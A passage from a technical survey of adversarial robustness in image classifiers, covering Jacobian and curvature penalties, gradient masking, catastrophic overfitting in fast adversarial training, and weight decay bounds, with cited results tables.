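| Ordinary | 99.1% | 20.7% | 88.8% | 1.2% |
| Adversarial | 99.0% | 22.4% | 88.9% | 1.2% |
| Loss-gradient penalty | 99.3% | 23.4% | 88.6% | 1.4% |
| Cross-Lipschitz penalty | 98.6% | 29.0% | 88.9% | 2.1% |
| Jacobian penalty | 98.4% | 34.2% | 89.2% | 3.4% |

The Jacobian penalty nearly tripled the distortion on CIFAR-10 with no loss of accuracy. But adversarial training hardly improved on ordinary training in this comparison, so it was a weak baseline, and the tests did not include PGD. Under JSMA, an attack that changes only a few pixels, the loss-gradient penalty did better than the Jacobian penalty on MNIST. Jakubovitz and Giryes attribute this to a mismatch between the attack and the Euclidean norm behind their penalty.

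The cross-Lipschitz penalty sums $\|J_j-J_k\|_2^2$ over pairs of classes. Jakubovitz and Giryes consider it more expensive because the number of pairs grows as $K^2$, but expanding the squares gives

$$\sum_{j,k}\|J_j-J_k\|_2^2=2K\|J\|_F^2-2\Big\|\sum_kJ_k\Big\|_2^2,$$

which needs only the $K$ rows. The last term is the part of the Jacobian that all the scores share, and it has no effect on the predictions. A final linear layer can remove it by subtracting the average score from every score, which lowers the Jacobian penalty and leaves the loss unchanged. At the minimum, the two penalties then differ only by the constant $2K$. Differences in the coefficients or the optimisation therefore probably explain much of the gap between them in the table.

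### Estimating the norm with one backward pass

Computing the whole Jacobian takes a backward pass for every class, which is impractical for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, estimate its norm from a single random combination of the scores. If $v$ is a random unit vector with $K$ entries, then

$$\|J\|_F^2=K\,\mathbb E_v\big[\|J^\top v\|_2^2\big].$$

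Each entry of $v$ has an average square of $1/K$, and the products of different entries average to zero, so only the squared lengths of the rows of $J$ remain in the average. For each example, one draws $v$, computes the single number $v^\top z$, and differentiates it with respect to the input. Multiplying the squared length of that gradient by $K$ gives the estimate. A further backward pass gives the derivatives with respect to the weights, as in double backpropagation.

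In the three-class example, $v=(1,0,0)$ and $v=(0,1,0)$ both give an estimate of 15, and $v=(0,0,1)$ gives 30. Their average is the correct value, 20. A single estimate is rough, but Hoffman and colleagues proved that its variance is at most $2(K-1)/(K+2)$ times the square of the true value. Its standard deviation is therefore less than about 1.4 times the true value, however many classes there are. For ten classes, averaging over a batch of 100 images reduces the relative error to about 0.12, if the errors are independent.

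Varga and colleagues had already used the same projection. Hoffman and colleagues added the error analysis and tested the method against attacks. With one projection per image, training a small digit classifier took about 1.3 times as long as ordinary training, and the largest slowdown they saw was about twofold. The resulting networks were almost identical to those trained with the exact penalty.

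On MNIST the penalty reduced the average Jacobian norm from 32.9 to 1.1, while weight decay reduced it to 4.6, and clean accuracy stayed at about 99%. On CIFAR-10 the penalty reduced a small convolutional network's Jacobian norm from 115 to 4.0 and its accuracy from 76.8% to 75.4%. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, raised accuracy to 80.7% and the norm to 184, so a network can classify clean images well without a small Jacobian.

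The digit networks trained with the penalty resisted PGD attacks better than networks trained on FGSM images. But the FGSM perturbations changed each pixel by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is 1/25 of the limit Goodfellow and colleagues had used on digits. When Hoffman and colleagues combined the penalty with adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the results under strong PGD attacks were mixed.

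A Jacobian penalty can also help a model whose outputs become its next inputs. If each step multiplies an error by 1.1, the error grows 117-fold over fifty steps, but if each step multiplies it by 0.95, less than a tenth remains. Fang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unraveling and Improving Generalization in World Models*, applied the penalty to models that predict the future of a simulated environment, which made the models' long-range predictions more accurate.

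### Which norm fits which attack

For a linear classifier with one score, the dual norm gives the worst change that an attack can cause. With several scores we also have to choose how to measure the change in the output. The operator norm from $\ell_p$ to $\ell_q$ is

$$\|J\|_{p\to q}=\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le1}\|J\delta\|_q.$$

The table gives its value for the three-class Jacobian.

| Limit on δ | Largest change in one score ($q=\infty$) | Euclidean change in all the scores ($q=2$) |
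|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | Largest entry: 3 | Longest column: 3.74 |
| $\ell_2$ | Longest row: 3.16 | Largest singular value: 3.87 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | Largest row sum of absolute values: 4 | No simple formula: 5.10 |

Computing the $\ell_\infty$-to-$\ell_2$ norm is NP-hard, so no efficient exact method is likely to exist for large matrices.

A classifier's decision depends on differences between scores, so the best first-order estimate of the distance to a decision boundary applies the dual norm to $J_c-J_k$. For an $\ell_\infty$ attack on the prediction with 90% confidence, the differences have $\ell_1$ norms of 4 and 7, and the estimated distance to the nearest boundary is 3.11/7, or about 0.44.

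The Frobenius norm measures the effect of random noise better than that of any of these attacks. Independent noise with standard deviation $\eta$ in every input changes the scores by $\eta\|J\|_F$ in root mean square, which matches Bishop's noise penalty. The norm is also an upper bound on the largest singular value, but it can be $\sqrt K$ times too large. Surprisingly, Hoffman and colleagues' penalty made an ImageNet network more robust to attacks but not visibly more robust to random noise. They suggest that the network already tolerated noise well.

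### Adversarial training as an operator norm

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, proved a direct link between PGD and these norms. Their theorem concerns networks with ReLU or other piecewise linear units, in which the input space splits into regions where the network is exactly linear. If the whole ball of allowed perturbations lies in one region, then

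$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_q=\varepsilon\|J\|_{p\to q}.$$

Training against this attack therefore penalises the operator norm at each training example. The theorem covers values of 1, 2 and ∞ for $p$ and $q$, and also shows that the steps of the two algorithms match. In the limit of an infinite step size, PGD becomes the power method, which finds the largest singular value by repeatedly multiplying a vector by $J$ and $J^\top$. In the three-class example, starting from $\delta=(1,0)$ changes the scores by 2.45, and three further rounds increase the change to 3.16, 3.74 and 3.86, close to the maximum of 3.87.

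The title is broader than the theorem. The attack in the theorem maximises the change in the scores, whereas ordinary adversarial training maximises the cross-entropy loss, which always pushes the scores in the direction $p-y$. The equivalence is also between two procedures, either of which may miss the true maximum. *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (Tsyganov, Frolov and colleagues, 2025) shows that for the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1, the power method gives an $\ell_2$-to-$\ell_\infty$ norm of 1 instead of 2 from about 30% of random starts.

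Roth and colleagues use their result to explain why loss-gradient penalties and one-step attacks protect poorly against PGD. Both use a single backward pass, and the direction it gives may be far from the most damaging one. The three-class example partly supports this. If the scores are linear and the confidence is 90%, an attacker who follows the loss gradient reaches a boundary at a distance of 0.76, and one who follows the direction of the largest singular value reaches it at 0.66. The shortest distance to a boundary is 0.62.

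Roth and colleagues tested a penalty on the largest singular value of the Jacobian at each CIFAR-10 example, choosing its weight so that the penalised network had the same clean accuracy as an adversarially trained one. The two networks were then equally robust to ten-step PGD, both for a seven-layer architecture and for a much larger one. The penalty took as much computation as adversarial training, so the practical gain is small. They expect the Frobenius penalty to protect less well against multi-step $\ell_2$ attacks, but did not include it in the comparison.

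### A penalty on the most influential pixel

Tsyganov and colleagues tested a penalty on the Jacobian's two-to-infinity norm, which is the length of its longest row. They write the Jacobian with a row for each input and a column for each class, so the penalty applies to the pixel value with the largest effect on the scores. In the usual layout, the same quantity is the length of the longest column, which is the $\ell_1$-to-$\ell_2$ norm.

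To avoid building the matrix, they multiply $JJ^\top$ (in their layout) by vectors of random signs, which gives noisy estimates of every squared row length. They then compute the length of the row with the largest estimate. Training uses four random vectors, so the chosen pixel is probably often influential but not the most influential.

They trained a WideResNet-16-10, a wide convolutional network, on CIFAR-100 and on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The attacks were FGSM and two-step PGD with $\varepsilon=2/255$. The table shows accuracy under PGD, averaged over three runs.

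| Penalty | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7% | 20.2% |
| Frobenius norm | 13.3% | 20.7% |
| Two-to-infinity norm | 14.5% | 23.4% |

On TinyImageNet, penalties on the spectral norm and the infinity norm gave 20.0% and 19.7%, no better than ordinary training. The two-to-infinity penalty did best on both datasets, but the attack was weak, with only two steps, and the comparison doesn't include an adversarially trained network. The CIFAR-100 figure is also far below RobustBench's best, which was measured under stronger attacks at four times the radius. According to the table of norms, the two-to-infinity penalty would suit an $\ell_1$ attack better than the $\ell_\infty$ attacks used here.

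### The cost of driving the Jacobian to zero

A constant function has a zero Jacobian, and no perturbation of the input can change its output, but it is useless as a classifier. Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* that forcing the Jacobian to zero makes a piecewise linear network constant within each linear region and severely degrades its performance.

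If the Jacobian is zero in every region, the network is constant everywhere, because it is continuous and constant on each region. A penalty applied only at the training examples is less restrictive. Roth and colleagues describe an ideal robust classifier as nearly constant around the data of each class, with sharp transitions between classes. Such a classifier has almost no slope at the examples and is still accurate. In practice, Hoffman and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network lost only 1.4 points of accuracy when its Jacobian norm fell by a factor of almost 30.

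Walker and colleagues also ask which Jacobian is most robust if it cannot be zero. Near an input $x$, write the scores as $Jx+b$. For a correctly classified input, the distance to the boundary with class $k$ is

$$\frac{(J_c-J_k)x}{\|J_c-J_k\|_2}+\frac{b_c-b_k}{\|J_c-J_k\|_2}.$$

The first fraction is at most $\|x\|_2$ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, with equality when $J_c-J_k$ points along $x$. Shrinking $J$ does not change this fraction, and it can increase the second only if the offsets in $b$ already favour the correct class. Walker and colleagues limit the size of the second fraction, which rules out the constant solution. The most robust Jacobian then has rank one, with every row a multiple of the training input. In their experiments on digits, networks moved away from this alignment as data augmentation filled in the space between examples, so the result describes sparse datasets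 better than dense ones.

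## When the loss is not locally linear

Suppose changing one input by $\delta$ raises the loss by $50\delta^2$. The gradient at the original input is zero, so a gradient penalty is also zero, yet a perturbation of 0.2 raises the loss by 2. The whole increase comes from the remainder, the difference between the loss and its linear approximation. The second derivative is 100, so the general bound of $M\varepsilon^2/2$ on the remainder, with $M = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, also gives 2.

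A large remainder can make a weak attack fail, so that a model looks more robust than it is. It can also ruin adversarial training if the training attack relies on the loss being linear.

### Gradient masking

FGSM leaves this input unchanged, because the sign of a zero gradient is zero. An attacker who first moves the input by 0.01 in either direction finds a slope of 1 and can follow it to the edge of the allowed set. This is a simple case of gradient masking, where gradient-based attacks fail even though adversarial examples exist.

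One-step attacks can greatly overstate robustness, even on an undefended network. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at a radius of 4/255. It had 38.0% accuracy under FGSM but 0.2% under 20-step PGD. After they fine-tuned it on adversarial examples, its accuracy was 61.0% under FGSM and 56.9% under PGD.

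Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one machine learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks defeated six of those completely and the seventh partially. The paper lists five warning signs of masked gradients.

| Warning sign | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| One-step attacks beat multi-step attacks | Extra steps should only help |
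| Black-box attacks beat white-box attacks | A white-box attacker has strictly more information |
| Attacks of unlimited size sometimes fail | With no limit, accuracy should fall to 0% |
| Random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss | Gradients should make the search easier |
| A much larger radius does not make attacks more successful | The larger set contains the smaller one |

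Athalye and colleagues warn that these signs may not cover every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers came to treat the list as a sufficient test. A model that shows none of the signs may still have masked gradients, particularly if its defence adds random noise inside the network.

### Catastrophic overfitting

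Training can also produce masked gradients that nobody designed. One-step adversarial training lowers the loss at a fixed distance $\varepsilon$ from each example, but not necessarily at the points in between. Suppose that the loss along the attack direction is

$$L(t)=0.1+8\,\frac t\varepsilon\Big(1-\frac t\varepsilon\Big).$$

FGSM jumps from $t=0$ to $t=\varepsilon$, where the loss is again 0.1. At $t=\varepsilon/2$ the loss is 2.1, and an attack with smaller steps would find that peak. FGSM training never evaluates the loss there, so it does nothing to remove the peak.

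In catastrophic overfitting, a network suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step attacks while its accuracy under the one-step training attack rises. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) observed this on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255 in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Within an epoch, the cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in the allowed set also fell from 0.95 to 0.05, so the two gradients became almost perpendicular.

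*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) tested a collapsed network with FGSM at several radii. The network's accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but was unexpectedly high at 6/255, which matches the last warning sign. The first sign was absent, because PGD succeeds on such networks where FGSM fails.

Two attack steps may not be enough to prevent the collapse. In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) trained a wide network on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, varying the number of PGD steps. Training with one or two steps gave 0% accuracy under a strong attack, while four steps gave 45.9% and sixteen gave 46.1%.

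The collapse can also happen in a shallow network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it with a single layer of four filters, one of which became an edge detector that greatly amplifies small noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the cosine from 0.08 to 0.71.

A common fix is to start FGSM from a random point in the allowed set. One explanation for why this helps was that it makes the training perturbations more varied. To test this, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with PGD but changed every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$, as FGSM does. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, against 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so the extra variety was not necessary.

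They argue that a random start helps because it shortens the average perturbation, which reduces the remainder. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 reached 45.4% robust accuracy, almost the same as the 45.6% with a random start. With the full step of 8/255, plain FGSM reached 36.4%, even though they stopped all three runs before any collapse. A random start raised the largest radius at which training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was 0%.

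Teymourian and colleagues put more weight on variety, but their own results mostly support the explanation based on length. Their method estimates the best step from two slopes. If the slope along the attack direction is $s_0$ at the start and $s_1$ after a step of $\alpha$, a quadratic loss with $s_1<s_0$ peaks at

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-s_1/s_0}.$$

In the example with a peak halfway, $s_1=-s_0$, so the formula gives $\varepsilon/2$. The actual algorithm replaces $\alpha$ in the numerator with a constant, averages the slope ratio over earlier batches, and draws each pixel's step at random between zero and the result. On a set of medical images, the full method had 45.6% accuracy under ten-step PGD. Removing the random draw reduced accuracy to 45.4%, while removing the estimated step size reduced it to 17.2%.

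The cosine between the same two gradients can also give early warning that accuracy under PGD and FGSM will diverge. In one reported run, it began to fall about 50 updates before the divergence was visible. One-step training already computes both gradients, so this check needs almost no extra computation.

### Penalising the curvature

The collapse can also be prevented by adding a penalty that limits the remainder. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did not train on attacked images at all. Their method, CURE, penalises the change in the input gradient over a short distance $h$:

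$$\big\|\nabla_xL(x+hz)-\nabla_xL(x)\big\|_2^2,\qquad z=\frac{\mathrm{sign}(g)}{\|\mathrm{sign}(g)\|_2}.$$

For small $h$, this is $h^2\|Hz\|_2^2$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. Averaging $\|Hz\|_2^2$ over random Gaussian directions would give the squared Frobenius norm of $H$, but that takes many backward passes. A single direction works well because few eigenvalues of $H$ are large and the gradient tends to point towards the most curved direction. The average cosine between the two was 0.43 in an ordinary network and 0.90 after adversarial fine-tuning.

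In the opening example, moving the input by $h=0.1$ changes the gradient from 0 to 10, so the penalty is 100. (The sign of a zero gradient gives no direction, but real gradients are rarely exactly zero.) A finite step also matters for ReLU networks because it can cross a kink, while the second derivatives of their scores are zero almost everywhere.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used $h=1.5$. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this moves each pixel by about 7/255, close to the attack radius. (They give the range as 0 to 255, but the step would then be only 0.03 of one pixel level, which hardly fits their aim of measuring larger-scale changes.)

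They also derived how curvature shortens the distance to an adversarial example. Let $c$ be the rise in loss needed to cause an error and $\nu$ the largest eigenvalue of $H$. If the loss is quadratic near $x$, every $\ell_2$ perturbation that causes an error has a length of at least

$$\frac{\|g\|_2}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|_2^2}}-1\right).$$

With $c=2$ and a gradient norm of 5, the first-order estimate of the distance is 0.40. The bound is 0.31 for a curvature of $\nu=10$ and 0.16 for $\nu=100$. As the gradient approaches zero, the bound approaches $\sqrt{2c/\nu}$, which gives the correct value of 0.2 in the opening example.

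The next table shows results on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD at 8/255. The CURE networks started from normally trained networks and needed only 20 more epochs.

| Network | CURE: clean | CURE: robust | Adversarial: clean | Adversarial: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 81.2% | 36.3% | 79.4% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 83.1% | 41.4% | 87.3% | 45.8% |

The abstract calls this robustness on par with adversarial training, which is generous given gaps of 4 to 7 points. However, the robustness does not seem to come from masked gradients. A 100-step attack reduced the wide network's accuracy only to 41.1%, and an attack without gradients was weaker, leaving it at 44.5%.

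CURE measures curvature only near the training examples. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) instead penalises an upper bound on curvature that holds for every possible input. If no layer can magnify a change in its input, this bound is the sum of the layers' own curvature bounds. However, a bound built layer by layer can be much larger than the true curvature.

### Penalising the error of the linear approximation

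Qin and colleagues penalise the remainder itself. Their local linearity measure is its largest absolute value within the allowed set:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon,x)=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big|L(x+\delta)-L(x)-\delta^\top g\big|.$$

It is 2 in the opening example at a radius of 0.2. No allowed perturbation can raise the loss by more than $|\delta^\top g|+\gamma(\varepsilon,x)$, so they minimise

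$$L(x)+\lambda\,\gamma(\varepsilon,x)+\mu\,|\delta_\gamma^\top g|,$$

where $\delta_\gamma$ is the perturbation at which the linear approximation is worst. To find it, the algorithm starts from a random perturbation and takes a few gradient steps that increase the approximation error. It then updates the weights on the whole objective.

For a linear model with squared loss, $\gamma$ is $\varepsilon^2\|\beta\|_*^2$, the ridge term that a gradient penalty omits. With $\lambda=\mu=1$, the objective equals the exact worst-case loss $(|r|+\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*)^2$, so it penalises large weights even when the model fits an example perfectly.

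In some cases $\gamma$ is enough without the gradient term. For cross-entropy, if we ignore the curvature of the network's scores, Qin and colleagues show that

$$|\delta^\top g|\le\sqrt{2\gamma/p_y},$$

where $p_y$ is the predicted probability of the correct class. A confident correct prediction with a small $\gamma$ must therefore also have a small first-order term. With $\mu=0$ and only two search steps, their CIFAR-10 network had 44.5% accuracy under their strongest attack, whereas two-step adversarial training gave 0%. The short search probably suffices because training makes the loss more linear, and a nearly linear loss is easy to search.

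The next table compares the full method, local linearity regularisation (LLR), with adversarial training. The CIFAR-10 attack targets every wrong class in turn. The ImageNet attack is untargeted and covers the first 1,000 test images.

| Dataset and radius | LLR: clean | LLR: robust | Adversarial: clean | Adversarial: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 86.3% | 52.8% | 85.3% | 49.8% |
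| ImageNet, 4/255 | 72.7% | 47.0% | 69.2% | 39.7% |
| ImageNet, 16/255 | 51.2% | 6.1% | 64.1% | 6.3% |

At 4/255, the ImageNet network needed two search steps instead of 30 and trained in 7 hours instead of 36 on the same number of processors. At 16/255, LLR gave no more robustness and lowered clean accuracy by 13 points. Even at 4/255, it may not be necessary to control the remainder explicitly. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues got higher robust accuracy on ImageNet with a gradient penalty that has no such term, although they used a different network.

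The ranking on CIFAR-10 depends on the attack. Under a weaker, untargeted attack, adversarial training had 55.3% accuracy and LLR had 55.0%. The stronger attack lowered these by 5.5 and 2.1 points, which put LLR ahead. Qin and colleagues suggest that adversarial training's larger drop may mean it also masks gradients to some extent, although Athalye and colleagues had found no evidence of this in the network they tested.

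CURE networks were less accurate under the same strong attack. The published network scored 37.6%, and Qin and colleagues' own version, which used smooth activation functions, scored 45.4%.

*Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) similarly penalises the linear approximation error to prevent catastrophic overfitting, and it also rescales the attack step.

### Keeping the gradients aligned

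FGSM does not need a perfectly linear loss. In logistic regression the loss is curved, but its gradient always points along the weight vector, so FGSM still finds the worst $\ell_\infty$ perturbation. What matters there is the direction of the gradient. Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore add a penalty called GradAlign to FGSM training:

$$1-\cos\big(\nabla_xL(x),\,\nabla_xL(x+\eta)\big),$$

where each entry of $\eta$ is random between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. The penalty needs two input gradients per example and double backpropagation, which makes training about three times slower than with FGSM alone.

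GradAlign's cosine ignores the gradient's size. On the loss $50\delta^2$ with $\varepsilon=0.2$, the slope around an input at $\delta=0.3$ ranges from 10 to 50 over the allowed set, but it is always positive, so the penalty is zero. An input at 0.01 has an average penalty of 0.95, because almost half of the random points lie on the other side of the minimum, where the slope is negative. GradAlign therefore does not bound the remainder, and it relies on the FGSM examples to measure how much the loss rises.

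Andriushchenko and Flammarion also added a squared gradient penalty and CURE's penalty to FGSM training, tuning the weight of each. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 50-step PGD with ten restarts, averaged over five runs. They trained each network with the same perturbation radius as the attack.

| Training | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with a random start | 45.1% | 0.0% |
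| FGSM with a squared gradient penalty | 46.7% | 13.6% |
| FGSM with the CURE penalty | 47.3% | 25.4% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.6% | 28.9% |
| Ten-step PGD | 50.0% | 33.2% |

At 8/255, even the plain gradient penalty prevented the collapse. At 16/255 its results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 11 points, while the two penalties that compare gradients at different points gave consistent results. AutoAttack reduced GradAlign's accuracy to 44.5% at 8/255 and 20.6% at 16/255.

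One-step training does not always cause the collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw none on ImageNet at 2/255 or 4/255 with a ResNet-50, and GradAlign made little difference. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues saw one-step training fail at 4/255, but they used a Swin Transformer and a different training schedule.

Faster methods now give much of the same protection. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that aligning the network's scores instead of its gradients took half the time and worked better. They could then also drop the alignment step and keep only the noise added to the images.

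Pan and Yao (2026) compared more than twenty training methods in *FastAT Benchmark*, using the same network and settings. On CIFAR-10, GradAlign reached 48.0% accuracy under AutoAttack after 5,612 seconds of training. N-FGSM, which starts from larger random noise, reached 47.8% after 1,941 seconds, and PGD training with averaged weights reached 50.5% after 7,027 seconds.

Their results for ELLE, another penalty that encourages a locally linear loss, are a good reason not to rely on PGD alone. Over three runs, its accuracy averaged 47.2% under 50-step PGD but 32.5% under AutoAttack, with standard deviations of 9 and 25 points. These figures would fit two successful runs and one with about 37% accuracy under PGD but only 3% under AutoAttack, which would be severe gradient masking.

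### Crossing into another linear region

A penalty computed only at a training example depends on one linear region of a ReLU network, but a multi-step attack can move the input into other regions as it increases the loss.

Take two inputs, an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.2 and the loss

$$L(x_1,x_2)=x_1+10\max(0,\;x_1+x_2-0.1).$$

At the origin the ReLU unit is off and the gradient is $(1,0)$.

| Method | Perturbation | Rise in loss |
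|---|---|---|
| First-order estimate | – | 0.2 |
| FGSM | (0.2, 0) | 1.2 |
| PGD, eight steps of 0.04 | (0.2, 0.2) | 3.2 |

The third PGD step switches the unit on, and the gradient becomes $(11,10)$. PGD then also increases $x_2$, which had no effect on the loss at the origin. FGSM crosses the same boundary but never recomputes the gradient, so it leaves $x_2$ unchanged.

CURE can detect this unit only if its step $h$ is longer than 0.1. The largest linear approximation error is 3, so in principle LLR accounts for the whole rise. But its search starts from a random point, and in 72% of the allowed set the unit is off and the approximation error is flat, so the search has no gradient to follow. PGD on the loss itself can still follow the slope of $x_1$ across the boundary. Qin and colleagues used smooth activation functions, which avoid such completely flat regions.

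*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (Johnson and Rim, 2026) derives a penalty from the network's linear regions without computing input gradients. When one unit switches on or off, the matrix that maps inputs to scores changes by a rank-one matrix. In the example, switching the unit on adds $10\times(1,1)$ to the gradient.

For each hidden layer $\ell$, the method takes the difference between the layer's values after and before the ReLU and passes it through the remaining layers with the ReLUs left out. This gives a vector $\phi_\ell$ of changes to the scores. The penalty is the sum over layers of the loss at $f(x)+s\phi_\ell$, where $s$ is a random number between −1 and 1 and the target is the model's own prediction.

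The table shows accuracy on MNIST under AutoAttack. The radius is a fraction of the image's Euclidean length, and the PGD networks were trained at a radius of 0.075.

| Radius | Ordinary training | Expansion penalty | 3-step PGD | 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 98.6% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 0.075 | 88.4% | 94.9% | 96.2% | 96.6% |
| 0.15 | 17.5% | 60.3% | 72.5% | 76.0% |

Johnson and Rim emphasise that the penalty matches PGD training up to a radius of 0.02, but this is weak evidence because the undefended network loses less than one point there. The results at larger radii are more informative, because the penalty provides much of the protection of 40-step training in about a ninth of the time per epoch. Johnson and Rim attribute the remaining gap to their expansion, which describes the loss only near the original input, whereas PGD can follow it across activation boundaries.

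### Flat in the weights, flat in the inputs

Ordinary training may also limit the curvature with respect to the inputs. Gradient descent with learning rate $\alpha$ is unstable on a quadratic whose curvature exceeds $2/\alpha$, so with a learning rate of 0.1 it can settle only where the curvature with respect to the weights is at most about 20.

The first layer links this curvature to the inputs. If its weight matrix is $W$, then for any input change $d$,

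$$\Big(W+\frac{Wd\,x^\top}{\|x\|_2^2}\Big)x=W(x+d).$$

Changing the input by $d$ thus has the same effect on this example as changing the weights by a matrix of size $\|Wd\|_2/\|x\|_2$. If $\|x\|_2=10$ and $W$ doubles the length of $d$, a curvature of 20 with respect to the weights becomes $20\times(2/10)^2=0.8$ with respect to the input. This calculation is for the loss on one example, and a flat average loss is a weaker condition because a few examples can still have high curvature.

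*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* proves that, for SGD near convergence, the expected largest eigenvalue of $H$ is no higher with a larger constant learning rate than with a smaller one, up to constants. The proof requires a loss with continuous second derivatives, which excludes ReLU networks. It also assumes that a ratio involving each layer's activations, weights and sensitivity to the input does not fall as the learning rate rises.

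Raising the learning rate adds almost no computation, while explicit curvature penalties made training about four times slower in the same work. However, the experiments measure how stable attributions (maps of the inputs that most influenced a prediction) are, so they are not direct evidence about robust accuracy. The theorem also concerns curvature only at the input itself. In the two-input example, that curvature is zero at the origin, but the loss can still rise by 3.2 within the allowed set.

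## Weight decay and function norms in nonlinear models

In a linear model, the weights are the input gradient of the score, so penalising their size limits how much a perturbation can change the score. The input gradient of a deep network is a product of many weight matrices. Weight decay limits this product too, but the resulting bound is often too large to be useful.

### Multiplying the layers

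Consider a network with weight matrices $W_1,\dots,W_L$ and ReLU units after every layer except the last. Near an input $x$, each unit is either on or off. If the diagonal matrix $D_\ell(x)$ has a one for every unit that is on in layer $\ell$ and a zero for every unit that is off, the Jacobian of the scores is

$$J(x)=W_L\,D_{L-1}(x)\,W_{L-1}\cdots D_1(x)\,W_1.$$

Multiplying a vector by $W_\ell$ lengthens it by at most the spectral norm $\|W_\ell\|_2$, and multiplying it by $D_\ell$ never lengthens it. Therefore

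$$\|J(x)\|_2\le\prod_{\ell=1}^L\|W_\ell\|_2.$$

The right side is the same for every input, so it also bounds the network's Lipschitz constant.

Weight decay penalises the sum of squared weights, $S=\sum_\ell\|W_\ell\|_F^2$. (Biases do not appear in the Jacobian.) A matrix's spectral norm is at most its Frobenius norm, and the geometric mean of positive numbers is at most their arithmetic mean, so

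$$\prod_\ell\|W_\ell\|_2\le\prod_\ell\|W_\ell\|_F\le\Big(\frac SL\Big)^{L/2}.$$

In a ten-layer network, halving the sum of squared weights divides this last bound by 32.

Each step can make the bound much looser. For ten layers with a spectral norm of 2, the bound on the Lipschitz constant is 1,024. If the layers alternate between the diagonal matrices with entries $(2,½)$ and $(½,2)$, however, each layer cancels the scaling of the one before. The network then leaves positive inputs unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, so its true Lipschitz constant is 1. The Frobenius norm loosens the bound further in wide layers. An identity matrix of width 100 has a spectral norm of 1 and a Frobenius norm of 10, so for ten such layers the weight decay bound is ten billion.

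If the correct class outscores every other class by 3 points and the model's Lipschitz constant is 1, no $\ell_2$ perturbation shorter than $3/\sqrt2\approx2.1$ can change the prediction. If the constant is only known to be at most 1,024, the guaranteed distance is about 0.002.

Even the true Lipschitz constant does not measure robustness by itself. In an $L$-layer network without biases, multiplying every weight by $c$ multiplies the scores by $c^L$. Shrinking all the weights in a ten-layer network by 7% therefore roughly halves its Lipschitz constant but changes none of its decisions. Galloway and colleagues raise this objection to Lipschitz explanations of robustness. As in logistic regression, weight decay can make decisions more robust only by changing which function training finds.

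### Normalisation layers

Batch normalisation breaks even the loose link between the weights and the Lipschitz constant. If a unit's input is $w^\top x$, the normalised value is

$$\gamma\,\frac{w^\top x-\mathrm{mean}(w^\top x)}{\mathrm{sd}(w^\top x)}+b.$$

Multiplying $w$ by a positive constant scales the numerator and denominator equally, so the output stays the same. In practice, a small constant in the denominator makes this slightly inexact. With uncorrelated inputs of unit variance, the weights $(3,4)$ and $(0.3,0.4)$ both give the unit a slope of $\gamma(0.6,0.8)$, so weight decay can reduce the spectral norm tenfold without changing the function.

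With normalisation, the product of the spectral norms is no longer a valid bound. For example, if $w$ has length 1, $\gamma=1$ and the data have a standard deviation of 0.01 along $w$, normalisation magnifies any change in that direction a hundredfold.

Weight decay still affects how such a network trains. If the loss does not depend on the length of $w$, shrinking $w$ to a tenth of its length makes the gradient ten times as large, so a step with the same learning rate turns $w$ through an angle about 100 times as large. Decay therefore acts partly as an increase in the learning rate. It may still shrink $\gamma$ and the weights of any unnormalised layers in the usual way.

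### Weight decay against adversarial training, and with it

Galloway and colleagues extended their case for weight decay from logistic regression to image networks. They trained a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with a decay coefficient of 0.001 and no normalisation or biases. They compared it with Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained WideResNet, which has about 250 times as many parameters.

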